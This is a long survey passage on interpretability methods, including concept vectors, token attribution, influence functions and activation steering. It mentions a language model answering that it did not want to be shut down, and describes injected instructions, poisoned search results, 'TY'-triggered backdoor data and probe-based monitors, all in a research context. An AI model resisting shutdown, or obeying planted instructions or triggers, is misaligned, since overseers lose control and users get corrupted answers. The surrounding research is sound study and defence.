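*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of HIVE because people differ widely when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that HIVE hid the similarity values used by networks that compare a picture with stored image patches. These criticisms apply less to the task of choosing among four answers with Grad-CAM maps, because it has a correct answer and involves no stored patches.

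### The same network explained with two sets of pictures

Concept-based explanations name a property, which the fox maps did not do. In the retinopathy case, naming the property allowed a doctor to suggest a specific correction. But Colin and colleagues cite an experiment with synthetic pictures in which concept-based explanations did not help people find the features that biased a network.

One difficulty is that the explanation depends on the pictures used to illustrate the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of pictures with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which sorted photographs into 365 types of scene. For each collection, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the network's answer from the objects in a picture, which gave each concept a weight. The most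 important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was important for "corn field" only with Pascal.

Network Dissection, a method that names a unit after the concept it responds to most, had the same problem. It gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal collection. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

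Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in ADE20k and Pascal. Their classifiers recognised the concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.

The CAVs probably differ because the collections contain different scenes. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k pictures. Pahde and colleagues had shown that a classifier's weights adjust to variation in its examples that is unrelated to the concept, so the weights of two accurate classifiers can point in very different directions. Perpendicular CAVs do not necessarily give opposite TCAV scores, but they are a reason not to assume that a score would stay the same with different pictures.

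Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that resemble the network's training data. They admit that this advice is hard to follow because few large picture collections have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this order is plausible. They trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of an ImageNet network, and compared how well these recognised the concepts with how well the scene classifier recognised its classes. They used average precision, which is 100 percent if every picture that shows the concept ranks above every picture that doesn't, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

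The median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. For the bird data that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3 percent for the concepts and 65.9 percent for the species. A concept-based method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3 percent, using five concepts with lower scores: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes, and every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself.

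They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This may be too strict, because several weak signs can be reliable in combination. If a network had five independent signs of a bathroom, each right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote would be right 84 percent of the time. The network would be using every sign, even though each is less reliable than the conclusion. Comparing how easily concepts and classes are learned also somewhat favors the classes, because the scene classifier was trained to recognise them, while the concepts were learned only by a linear classifier on existing activations. Still, when a concept is much harder to recognise than the class, the importance an explanation gives it may reflect only that the two occur together.

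### How many concepts a reader can use

Network Dissection chose from a list of 1,197 concepts, and the bird version of the concept bottleneck used 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to work with either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example pictures for each class. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts they saw in a photograph. The software used these marks to score four classes, and the highest-scoring class served as the prediction of the network's answer.

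| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people noticed | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the network's answer, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 percent. The concept groups scored below 65 percent because people overlooked concepts or marked ones that were absent.

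Concepts had little advantage over examples (64.8 versus 60.0 percent). Individual results varied so much that the standard error of this difference would be about 7 points if the four groups were about equal in size. The study did not include gradient maps, so it cannot show whether people do better with concepts than with maps.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths and accuracies, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent preferred 64. This limit reflects participants' preferences more than their abilities, since prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and nobody had to mark 64. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

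### Concepts without names

These studies used concepts that people had already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that strong chess players might not yet have. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations.

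The search supplied the examples that a person supplies in TCAV. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and a clearly worse one. They then looked for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favors a vector that involves few units. In practice the difference must exceed some fixed amount, because a vector of zeros would otherwise be the smallest solution. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. No one had to name the concept or label any position.

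Schut and colleagues concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This produced many vectors. Some represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters to remove these.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each vector, the researchers found other positions in which the inequalities held. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time, and trained it on some of these positions. If the concept was useful, the early version should improve more on the remaining positions than it would after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

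The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions of variation in each set of activations. They kept a vector only if, for any number of directions, AlphaZero's reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1 percent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. A surviving concept is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in the human games, but a grandmaster might already know it even if it seldom appears in human play.

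Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They first worked without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough to justify a later queen sacrifice.

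All four agreed with AlphaZero more often afterwards. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to about 47 percent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 whole puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero.

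The more serious limitation is that the study had no control group. All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much they would have improved from practice alone, or from seeing AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues had made the comparison with unrelated positions for the early version of AlphaZero, but not for people. They acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, despite random assignment, and that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think such experienced players are less susceptible to this prompting, and call the result a proof of concept.

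The grandmasters also learned from example positions and moves, not from the vectors used to select them. Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common, so the study is evidence that people may learn from a concept that nobody can yet put into words.

### Readers of language models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studies the explanations that language models write about their own answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a slightly different follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. The study used 50 questions with seven follow-ups each.

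The explanations improved people's predictions, even though earlier research had found that such texts may not be faithful to how a model reaches its answer. Hong and Roth did not test token scores or concepts, so their result does not show which of those is more helpful to people who read explanations of a language model.

They also had two other language models do the same task. The weaker one gained about 31 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15, because the stronger one already predicted many answers without them. How useful an explanation appears therefore depends on what the reader can already do.

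Using models as readers is cheaper than recruiting people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture to predict the original model's outputs, and uses the gain in accuracy from adding explanations to estimate how much they would help people. It also gives the second model explanations for the test inputs, on the grounds that highlighting parts of an input adds no information. But highlighting could still reveal the answer, as the red and blue maps described earlier show.

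In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) compared concepts with word scores, which Hong and Roth had not done, but they used language models as the readers. These models had to predict the answers of text classifiers after seeing examples with concepts, word scores or written justifications. Explanations produced small gains for three of the four reader models, and concepts produced the clearest gains.

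These gains are weak evidence about human readers. The test contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the classifier, so a reader that always gave the right answer would score 50 percent. On several datasets, readers scored above 70 percent without any explanation, knowing only the task and the class names. They must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts confused them. The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "scholarship" and "professor". Readers averaged 71.2 percent with both methods.

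Hiding the class names prevents readers from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues added an explanation whose only concept was the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a text that the classifier had labelled "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real concept method. They recommend including such an explanation in any test with hidden names, so that researchers can see how much of a score comes from revealing the names.

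## Gradients over tokens and training examples in large language models

Gradients can link a language model's output to particular texts without requiring researchers to name a concept. Researchers differentiate the output with respect to the tokens' vectors to find which parts of a prompt mattered, as in a gradient map of an image. They can also find which training examples led to a behavior by differentiating with respect to the model's weights, because training changes the weights.

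### Choosing what to explain

An image classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, so the logit of that class is the obvious output to explain. A language model's answer usually has many tokens, and a researcher can explain one of them or the whole text. The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

log p(answer) = Σₜ log p(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Its gradient is therefore the sum of the tokens' gradients, but the tokens do not count equally. For a token c with probability p_c and logit z_c,

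∇ log p_c = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇z_c − ∇zᵢ)

where i runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a model begins an answer with "It", though "The" was equally likely, and later writes "Paris" with a probability of 99.9 percent. The alternatives have a total weight of 0.5 for the first word and 0.001 for the city. A map of the whole answer may then mostly explain why it began with "It". This is saturation again, now affecting the tokens the model was surest of.

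Explaining why an answer is right or wrong also requires choosing which token's logit to explain. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) works backward from the token of the correct answer. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, explaining the logit of "Sydney" shows what supported the mistake, while explaining the logit of "Canberra" shows what supported the right answer. Explaining the difference between the two logits shows what favored "Sydney" over "Canberra", but it may leave out the word "Australia", which could raise both.

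The user must also choose a unit, such as a token, a sentence or a passage. Summing the norms of the tokens' gradients favors long passages, because norms are never negative and noise therefore adds up instead of canceling. If every irrelevant token scores 0.1, a passage of 100 such tokens scores 10, while a ten-token sentence with one decisive token that scores 5 gets only 5.9. Averaging would correct this case, but it would give little weight to a single decisive token in a long passage.

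### Keeping the same number of words

Researchers usually test token scores by removing tokens and measuring how the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the result depends on whether they delete a token, replace it with another or set its vector to zero. *ICE* (2026) found that this dependence persisted across languages, and that with some prompts, explanations looked worse than random ones.

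*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports another problem in a test that treats each token's score as the probability of keeping it. A method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text, which helps the model reproduce its original prediction. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores did better on the test, 0.132 to 0.089, although they contained no information about the model.

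To compare methods fairly, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep 1.5 tokens on average. With α = 2 they become 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep 1.07 tokens on average and leave the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5 to 95 percent and summarise the results in one number. A keep test measures how closely the kept tokens reproduce the original next-token probabilities. A removal test measures how far those probabilities move when high-scoring tokens are more likely to be removed.

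They also introduced a method of their own, Grad-ELLM. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output, and multiplies it by each token's contribution to that output. It sets negative results to zero, so it cannot show which tokens opposed the prediction. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over five datasets, where higher is better:

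| Source of the scores | Keep test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in the last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Integrated gradients and gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores on the removal test. Grad-ELLM did best on this model and on two smaller ones, but its inventors designed the test, and for each model and dataset they chose the number of layers that scored best. On one of the smaller models, its lead came entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, it averaged 0.550, compared with 0.567 for attention weights. Integrated gradients was also at a disadvantage because Huang and Chan used only 16 points on the path, while earlier measurements on language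 models found that the error levelled off at around 500.

On the smaller models, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half the text. For most of these methods, a reader who looks at only a few highlighted words is therefore relying on the part of the ranking that did no better than random scores in this test. Huang and Chan do not know whether the highest-ranked tokens are wrong or whether the model needs more context than a few tokens provide.

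Their older-style tests, which remove or restore tokens strictly in order of rank, were more favorable to gradients. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient times input averaged 0.265 when tokens were removed, compared with 0.231 for random scores. Gradients therefore contain some information about which tokens matter, but the sizes of the scores are poor estimates of how much each token matters.

### Explaining the whole distribution

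The Jacobian Scopes of Liu and colleagues can explain a whole set of next-token probabilities instead of one logit. This is useful in translation, where several words may be acceptable. When a Llama model translated a line of Dante, Fisher Scope, the version for the whole distribution, traced the prediction "world" to the Italian "mondo". For a phrase with many possible translations, it gave high scores to several source words.

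Liu and colleagues tested their methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models predicted the last word of a passage from clues spread over many sentences, and translated German into English. Liu and colleagues set the vectors of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. On last-word prediction with Llama 3.2 1B, the summary score was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input, 1.19 for integrated gradients and 0.26 for random tokens.

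One of the new methods was significantly better than the best older one in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients did better in one, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Here too the researchers tested their own methods. They compared the best of their versions with the best older method in each combination, which slightly favors whichever group has more versions, and they gave integrated gradients only 20 points. Many of the gains were small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random tokens.

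More surprisingly, Fisher Scope did so well without being given the correct token, even though the test measured that token's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the input tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on. If so, a user can explain an open-ended answer without first choosing which word to explain.

All these scores describe the effects of small changes, but removing a token is a large change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that wherever the log-probability curves, estimating the effect of masking tokens from the gradient alone gives an error that grows with the square of the change. HETA adds second derivatives to correct for this, which requires more computation.

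### Finding a planted passage in a long document

Researchers can test explanation methods against a known answer by planting the passage responsible for an output in a long document. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in documents that averaged 10,000 to 18,000 words. They divided each document into 100-word passages and, after Llama 3.1 8B had given the wrong answer, tested how well each method identified the passages containing the instruction.

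Their gradient method took the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to each token's vector and added up the absolute values over a passage. Between 5 and 8 percent of the passages it selected contained the instruction. Only five or six of some 100 to 190 passages contained it, so guessing would give roughly 3 to 6 percent. The method also did little better than guessing on two of three tests in which attackers had planted five false texts among 50 search results.

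Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the gradients. Saturation may also contribute, because a small change to one copy of an instruction should matter little while four others remain. Leaving out one passage at a time, which uses no gradients, had precisions of only 0.17 to 0.21 in the long documents because removing one copy of the instruction left the others in place. The experiment tested one simple gradient score, so integrated gradients or gradient times input might have done better.

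TracLLM, the researchers' own method, divides the document into groups of passages and measures how much each group raises the probability of the answer. It keeps the best groups and halves them until single passages remain. Its precision was 0.94 to 0.98, and it took 6 to 11 minutes per document. A much simpler method, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the answer is, also had a precision of 0.94 to 0.98 but took about five seconds.

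The simple method should fail when an answer requires several passages. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. TracLLM can handle this case because it measures what a group adds when other groups are present. The planted instructions did not test this because each one was enough on its own.

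### Influence functions

Even a perfect account of how each prompt token affected a response would not show which training examples led the model to respond that way. The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this is usually infeasible because every example would require its own training run. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

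Let θ be the model's weights and ℓ(z, θ) its loss on a training example z. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives the actual next tokens a high probability. Training minimises the average loss L(θ) over n examples, and at the minimum its gradient is zero:

∇L(θ) = 0

Now give z a little extra weight, ε. The new minimum must satisfy

∇L(θ + Δθ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ + Δθ) = 0

For a small change, ∇L moves from zero to about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the change in the weights gives

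Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Any quantity f, such as the loss on an output that the user wants to explain, therefore changes by about

(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

If the result is positive, removing the example would raise the loss on the output, so the example made the output more likely.

The estimate's error is easy to calculate for a model with one weight, θ. Suppose the model learns the average of 0, 0, 0 and 4 by minimising the mean of ½(θ − z)² over the four numbers z. The trained weight is 1, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the example 4 is −3. The formula predicts that removing this example changes the weight by −0.75. The true change is −1, because the average of the other three numbers is 0. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be within 0.1 percent of the true change.

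The Hessian matters when a model has more than one weight. Suppose a model has two weights and the average loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second, so the Hessian H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the gradient be (10, 1) for a training example and (1, 1) for the output. Their dot product is 11, and 10 of that comes from the first weight. With H⁻¹ between the two gradients, the first weight contributes only 0.1 and the second contributes 1. The first weight contributes less because changing it would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data, so one example can barely move it.

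Both parts of the formula are hard to compute and store when a model has billions of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the gradient for each training example takes about 25 gigabytes, and the Hessian would have about 49 billion billion entries. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a way to shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which makes the gradients easier to store and reuse. Researchers still need to compute each full gradient once, and the shortening adds error to the estimates.

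The derivation also assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, which is not true of large neural networks. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable or inaccurate for larger networks.

### From shared wording to shared meaning

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact part would have about 280 trillion entries, while each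 of the two smaller matrices has about 17 million.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) found that the training texts with the most influence on a model's answers were related to those answers more abstractly as models grew. For an answer in which the model asked not to be shut down, the most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they were about related themes, such as survival and AI systems with humanlike emotions. Training texts in one language also had more influence on answers in another language in larger models. However, a training text had almost no influence if it stated the same fact as the prompt and answer but with the key phrases in the opposite order.

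These results are estimates from the formula, because nobody retrained a model of that size without the selected texts. They are also too old to describe current models. But they showed that the curvature correction was feasible for models with tens of billions of parameters, with heavy approximation and only part of the training data.

### Comparing activations and their gradients

Li and colleagues avoid gradients of the weights altogether. Their method, representation gradient tracing, takes the activations at the last token of a prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. The activations describe how the model has processed the prompt, and the gradient shows how they would have to change to make the response more likely. Joining the two vectors gives a signature h for each example, and the score is the cosine similarity

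cos(h_train, h_test)

A signature for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 kilobytes.

To create known answers, Li and colleagues mixed harmful, backdoored or false examples into otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data. The backdoored examples began with "TY", which taught the model to change the tone of its response whenever a prompt contained this trigger. The false examples replaced silver's chemical symbol, Ag, with Na. This is the share of planted examples among each method's ten highest-ranked ones, for Llama 2 7B:

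| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoored examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.759 |
| LESS (cosine similarity of shortened gradients) | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.363 |
| Representation gradient tracing | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Guessing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Influence functions found many of the false examples but did worse than guessing on the harmful ones. Li and colleagues point to response length, because shorter responses tend to have larger gradients and so can score high whatever their content. LESS did much better on the harmful examples, possibly because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size.

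Representation gradient tracing was also much faster in some cases. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, it took 22 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5 hours for one with 70 billion. Influence functions took 20 hours for the smaller model and ran out of memory for the larger one. When all the weights of the smaller model were trained, representation gradient tracing took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours.

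The method does not estimate cause and effect, because cosine similarity measures how similarly the model processes two examples, not how much an output would change without one of them. In these tests, the planted examples resembled each other and the test prompts, so a method that only recognised harmful requests could also have scored well. All the methods compared used gradients, so the results do not show whether a plain text search for "TY" would have found the backdoored examples just as easily.

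The signature also covers only the first token of the response, so it may miss a behavior that appears later. Li and colleagues tested their method on about 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning examples, a much smaller search than one over the trillions of tokens used to pretrain large models.

### Running influence backward

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question. Instead of asking how a training example affects an output, they ask how training on the output would affect the model's loss on the example. This works because the influence formula is symmetric. Leaving out the constant factor,

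∇ℓ(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(example) = ∇ℓ(example)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(output)

A small training step on the output, corrected for curvature, changes the loss on each training example by an amount proportional to this value.

DABGO makes two copies of the model. It adjusts one copy in ten steps to make the output more likely, and the other in ten steps to make it less likely. It then ranks training examples by the absolute difference between their losses in the two copies. It uses only the diagonal of a related matrix, with one number per weight, instead of the full Hessian. Measuring the losses requires only forward passes, so the search doesn't require computing or storing a gradient for every training example.

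The absolute difference discards the sign, so the ranking does not show whether an example made the output more or less likely. Each new output also requires running the whole training set through both copies again. This was manageable in the experiments, which used small models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia or 2 million tokens of literature.

In their main test, Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one step on the examples each method ranked highest, then measured the relative change in the output's probability. On Wikipedia, training on only the top example changed the probability by 134 percent with DABGO and 159 percent with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. With the top ten examples, DABGO led, 78 percent to 57 percent. On literature, a method that compares the meanings of texts led for the top example, but DABGO led clearly for the top 20.

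This test favors DABGO, because the effect of a training step on an example is almost the quantity that DABGO estimates in reverse. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the literature model without the selected examples. Removing the 20, 50 or 100 examples that DABGO chose raised the loss on the outputs more than removing the examples that other methods chose. Retraining comes much closer to measuring real influence, but they did this for only four outputs and a very small model. Word search succeeded on Wikipedia, which fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence in smaller models follows shared wording, so its success may not carry over to larger models.

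### Replacing the output with a concept

A search that starts from one output can find training examples that share its names, format or phrasing instead of the behavior that interests the user. *Concept Influence* (2026) makes this objection to ordinary influence functions and replaces the loss on the output with the activation of a concept vector. Let f_v(x) be the model's activation along a direction v when it processes a text x. Up to sign and a constant factor, the influence of a training example z is then

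∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where the gradients are again with respect to the weights. The direction v can come from a linear probe or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the model's activations. If v represents flattery, the formula estimates which training examples strengthened flattery in the model's activations for x, instead of which ones made the exact words of one flattering reply more likely.

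Using a concept vector makes the question more general, but it also introduces the weaknesses of CAVs. If the examples of flattery were also unusually long, the search may return long training texts. An example could also rank highly because it strengthens a concept that the model encodes but does not use.

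## Concept vectors and learned concept dictionaries in large language models

Researchers can derive the flattery vector in that formula from a language model in much the same way as they derive a CAV for stripes from an image classifier, using texts instead of photographs. Text examples are easier to obtain than pictures because researchers can generate as many as they need with a written instruction.

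### Contrasting prompts

A DeepLearning.AI article, *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy, hallucinations*, describes a typical procedure for computing a concept vector. Given a trait such as "evil" and a short definition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of opposite instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also wrote 40 neutral questions, including one about how to treat animals. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, then answered each question ten times under each instruction, giving 400 answers per instruction. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations for one set of answers from those for the opposite set.

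This is the difference of means that Pahde and colleagues recommended for CAVs, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) lists it among the ways to extract a steering vector. When both sets of responses answer the same questions, the topics cancel out, but any side effect of the instruction, such as a more theatrical tone, stays in the vector.

Researchers can test such a vector by detection or by steering. For detection, they compute the dot product of the vector with the activations of new texts, and check whether texts that contain the concept get higher values. For steering, they add the vector to the activations while the model is writing and read the result:

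new activations at token t = old activations at token t + εv

A positive ε should strengthen the concept, and a negative ε should suppress it. Detection tests whether the model encodes the concept, and steering tests whether the direction affects the output.

Steering changes the activations by a finite amount, so it can reveal effects that conceptual sensitivity, a derivative, misses where the logit is locally flat. But a large change may produce activations that no real text would produce, and the model's response to them is then weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

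Steering also does not show that the model was using the concept beforehand. A vector that directly raises the logits of words like "cover-up" and "hoax" would make any answer sound like a conspiracy theory, whether or not the model has a general concept of conspiracy thinking.

### Recursive feature machines

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) produced the largest set of named concept vectors in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, a preprint that *Science* published in February 2026. They find each vector with a recursive feature machine, a small predictor that repeatedly learns which directions in its input matter.

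The predictor's input is a vector of activations a from one layer of the language model, and its target y is 1 for prompts with the concept and 0 for prompts without it. It compares a with the training examples a₁ to a_n:

f(a) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(a, aᵢ)

K is a kernel, a measure of similarity that shrinks as the distance between two vectors grows. Fitting the weights αᵢ is an ordinary regression with a penalty on complexity. The special step comes next. The software takes the gradient of f at every training example and averages the outer products:

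M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ

M is a square table with one row and one column for each unit in the layer. It records the directions in which the predictor's output changes most. The software then measures distance with M,

distance² = (a − a′)ᵀ M (a − a′)

so differences along directions that matter count for more, and fits the predictor again. After several rounds, it keeps the M of the best predictor. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the single direction in which the predictor is most sensitive on average.

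Averaging the outer products of the gradients is different from averaging the gradients. If the gradients at two examples are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their average is (0, 1), which has no component along the first unit. The average outer product has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction of the larger changes. But an eigenvector has no inherent sign, so researchers must decide from the examples which direction means "more" of the concept. Neither sign would be right for both examples here, because the predictor's output increases with the first unit at one and decreases with it at the other.

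These are gradients of the small predictor, not of the language model. They show which differences in the activations distinguish the two sets of prompts, so, like a probe, they provide evidence of what the activations encode. Evidence about the language model's output has to come from steering.

The researchers applied the method to 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of fears (of marriage or of buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for a place (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). To find the "conspiracy theorist" vector, they would use 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When they added that vector to a model and asked it about the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth, it answered like a conspiracy theorist. According to UC San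 Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and applying a vector took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples.

Beaglehole and colleagues report that vectors transferred between human languages, that several could be added together, and that newer and larger models were easier to steer. Steering also improved performance on some tasks, such as translating programs from Python to C++. They take this as a sign that models contain more knowledge than their outputs show. The improvement shows that the ability was already present in the weights, since adding one vector could hardly supply the knowledge needed to write C++. It is weaker evidence that the vector represents the concept it is named after.

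### Reading the activations as a monitor

The same concept vectors can also be used to monitor a model's answers. A predictor that uses the activations' positions along these vectors can flag answers that contain hallucinations, which are false statements the model presents as fact. Beaglehole and colleagues found that such predictors detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than language models that judged the text directly. These predictors need access to the activations, so the researchers could not test them on closed commercial models such as Claude, though the companies that run those models could.

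Probes are appealing in large part because they add very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes probes on Llama-3.3-70B that detect high-stakes conversations. On datasets unlike the training data, they did about as well as monitors made from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using much less compute. The team suggests using a probe as a first filter and sending only flagged conversations to a more compute-intensive monitor.

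A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the concept, as long as the probe's warnings are accurate. But the warnings may be wrong if the probe relies on something that accompanies the concept in the probe's training data. For example, a hallucination probe that has learned to recognise obscure topics would miss a false statement about a familiar one.

### How failed steering can mislead

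If adding a vector has no visible effect, it is tempting to conclude that the model lacks the concept. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, show that the cause may be a detail of the procedure. Every prompt in these experiments ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn, and researchers have to choose the token from which they record activations. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept everything else fixed and compared choices on the 512 concepts. These are the shares of concepts for which steering Llama-3.1-8B succeeded:

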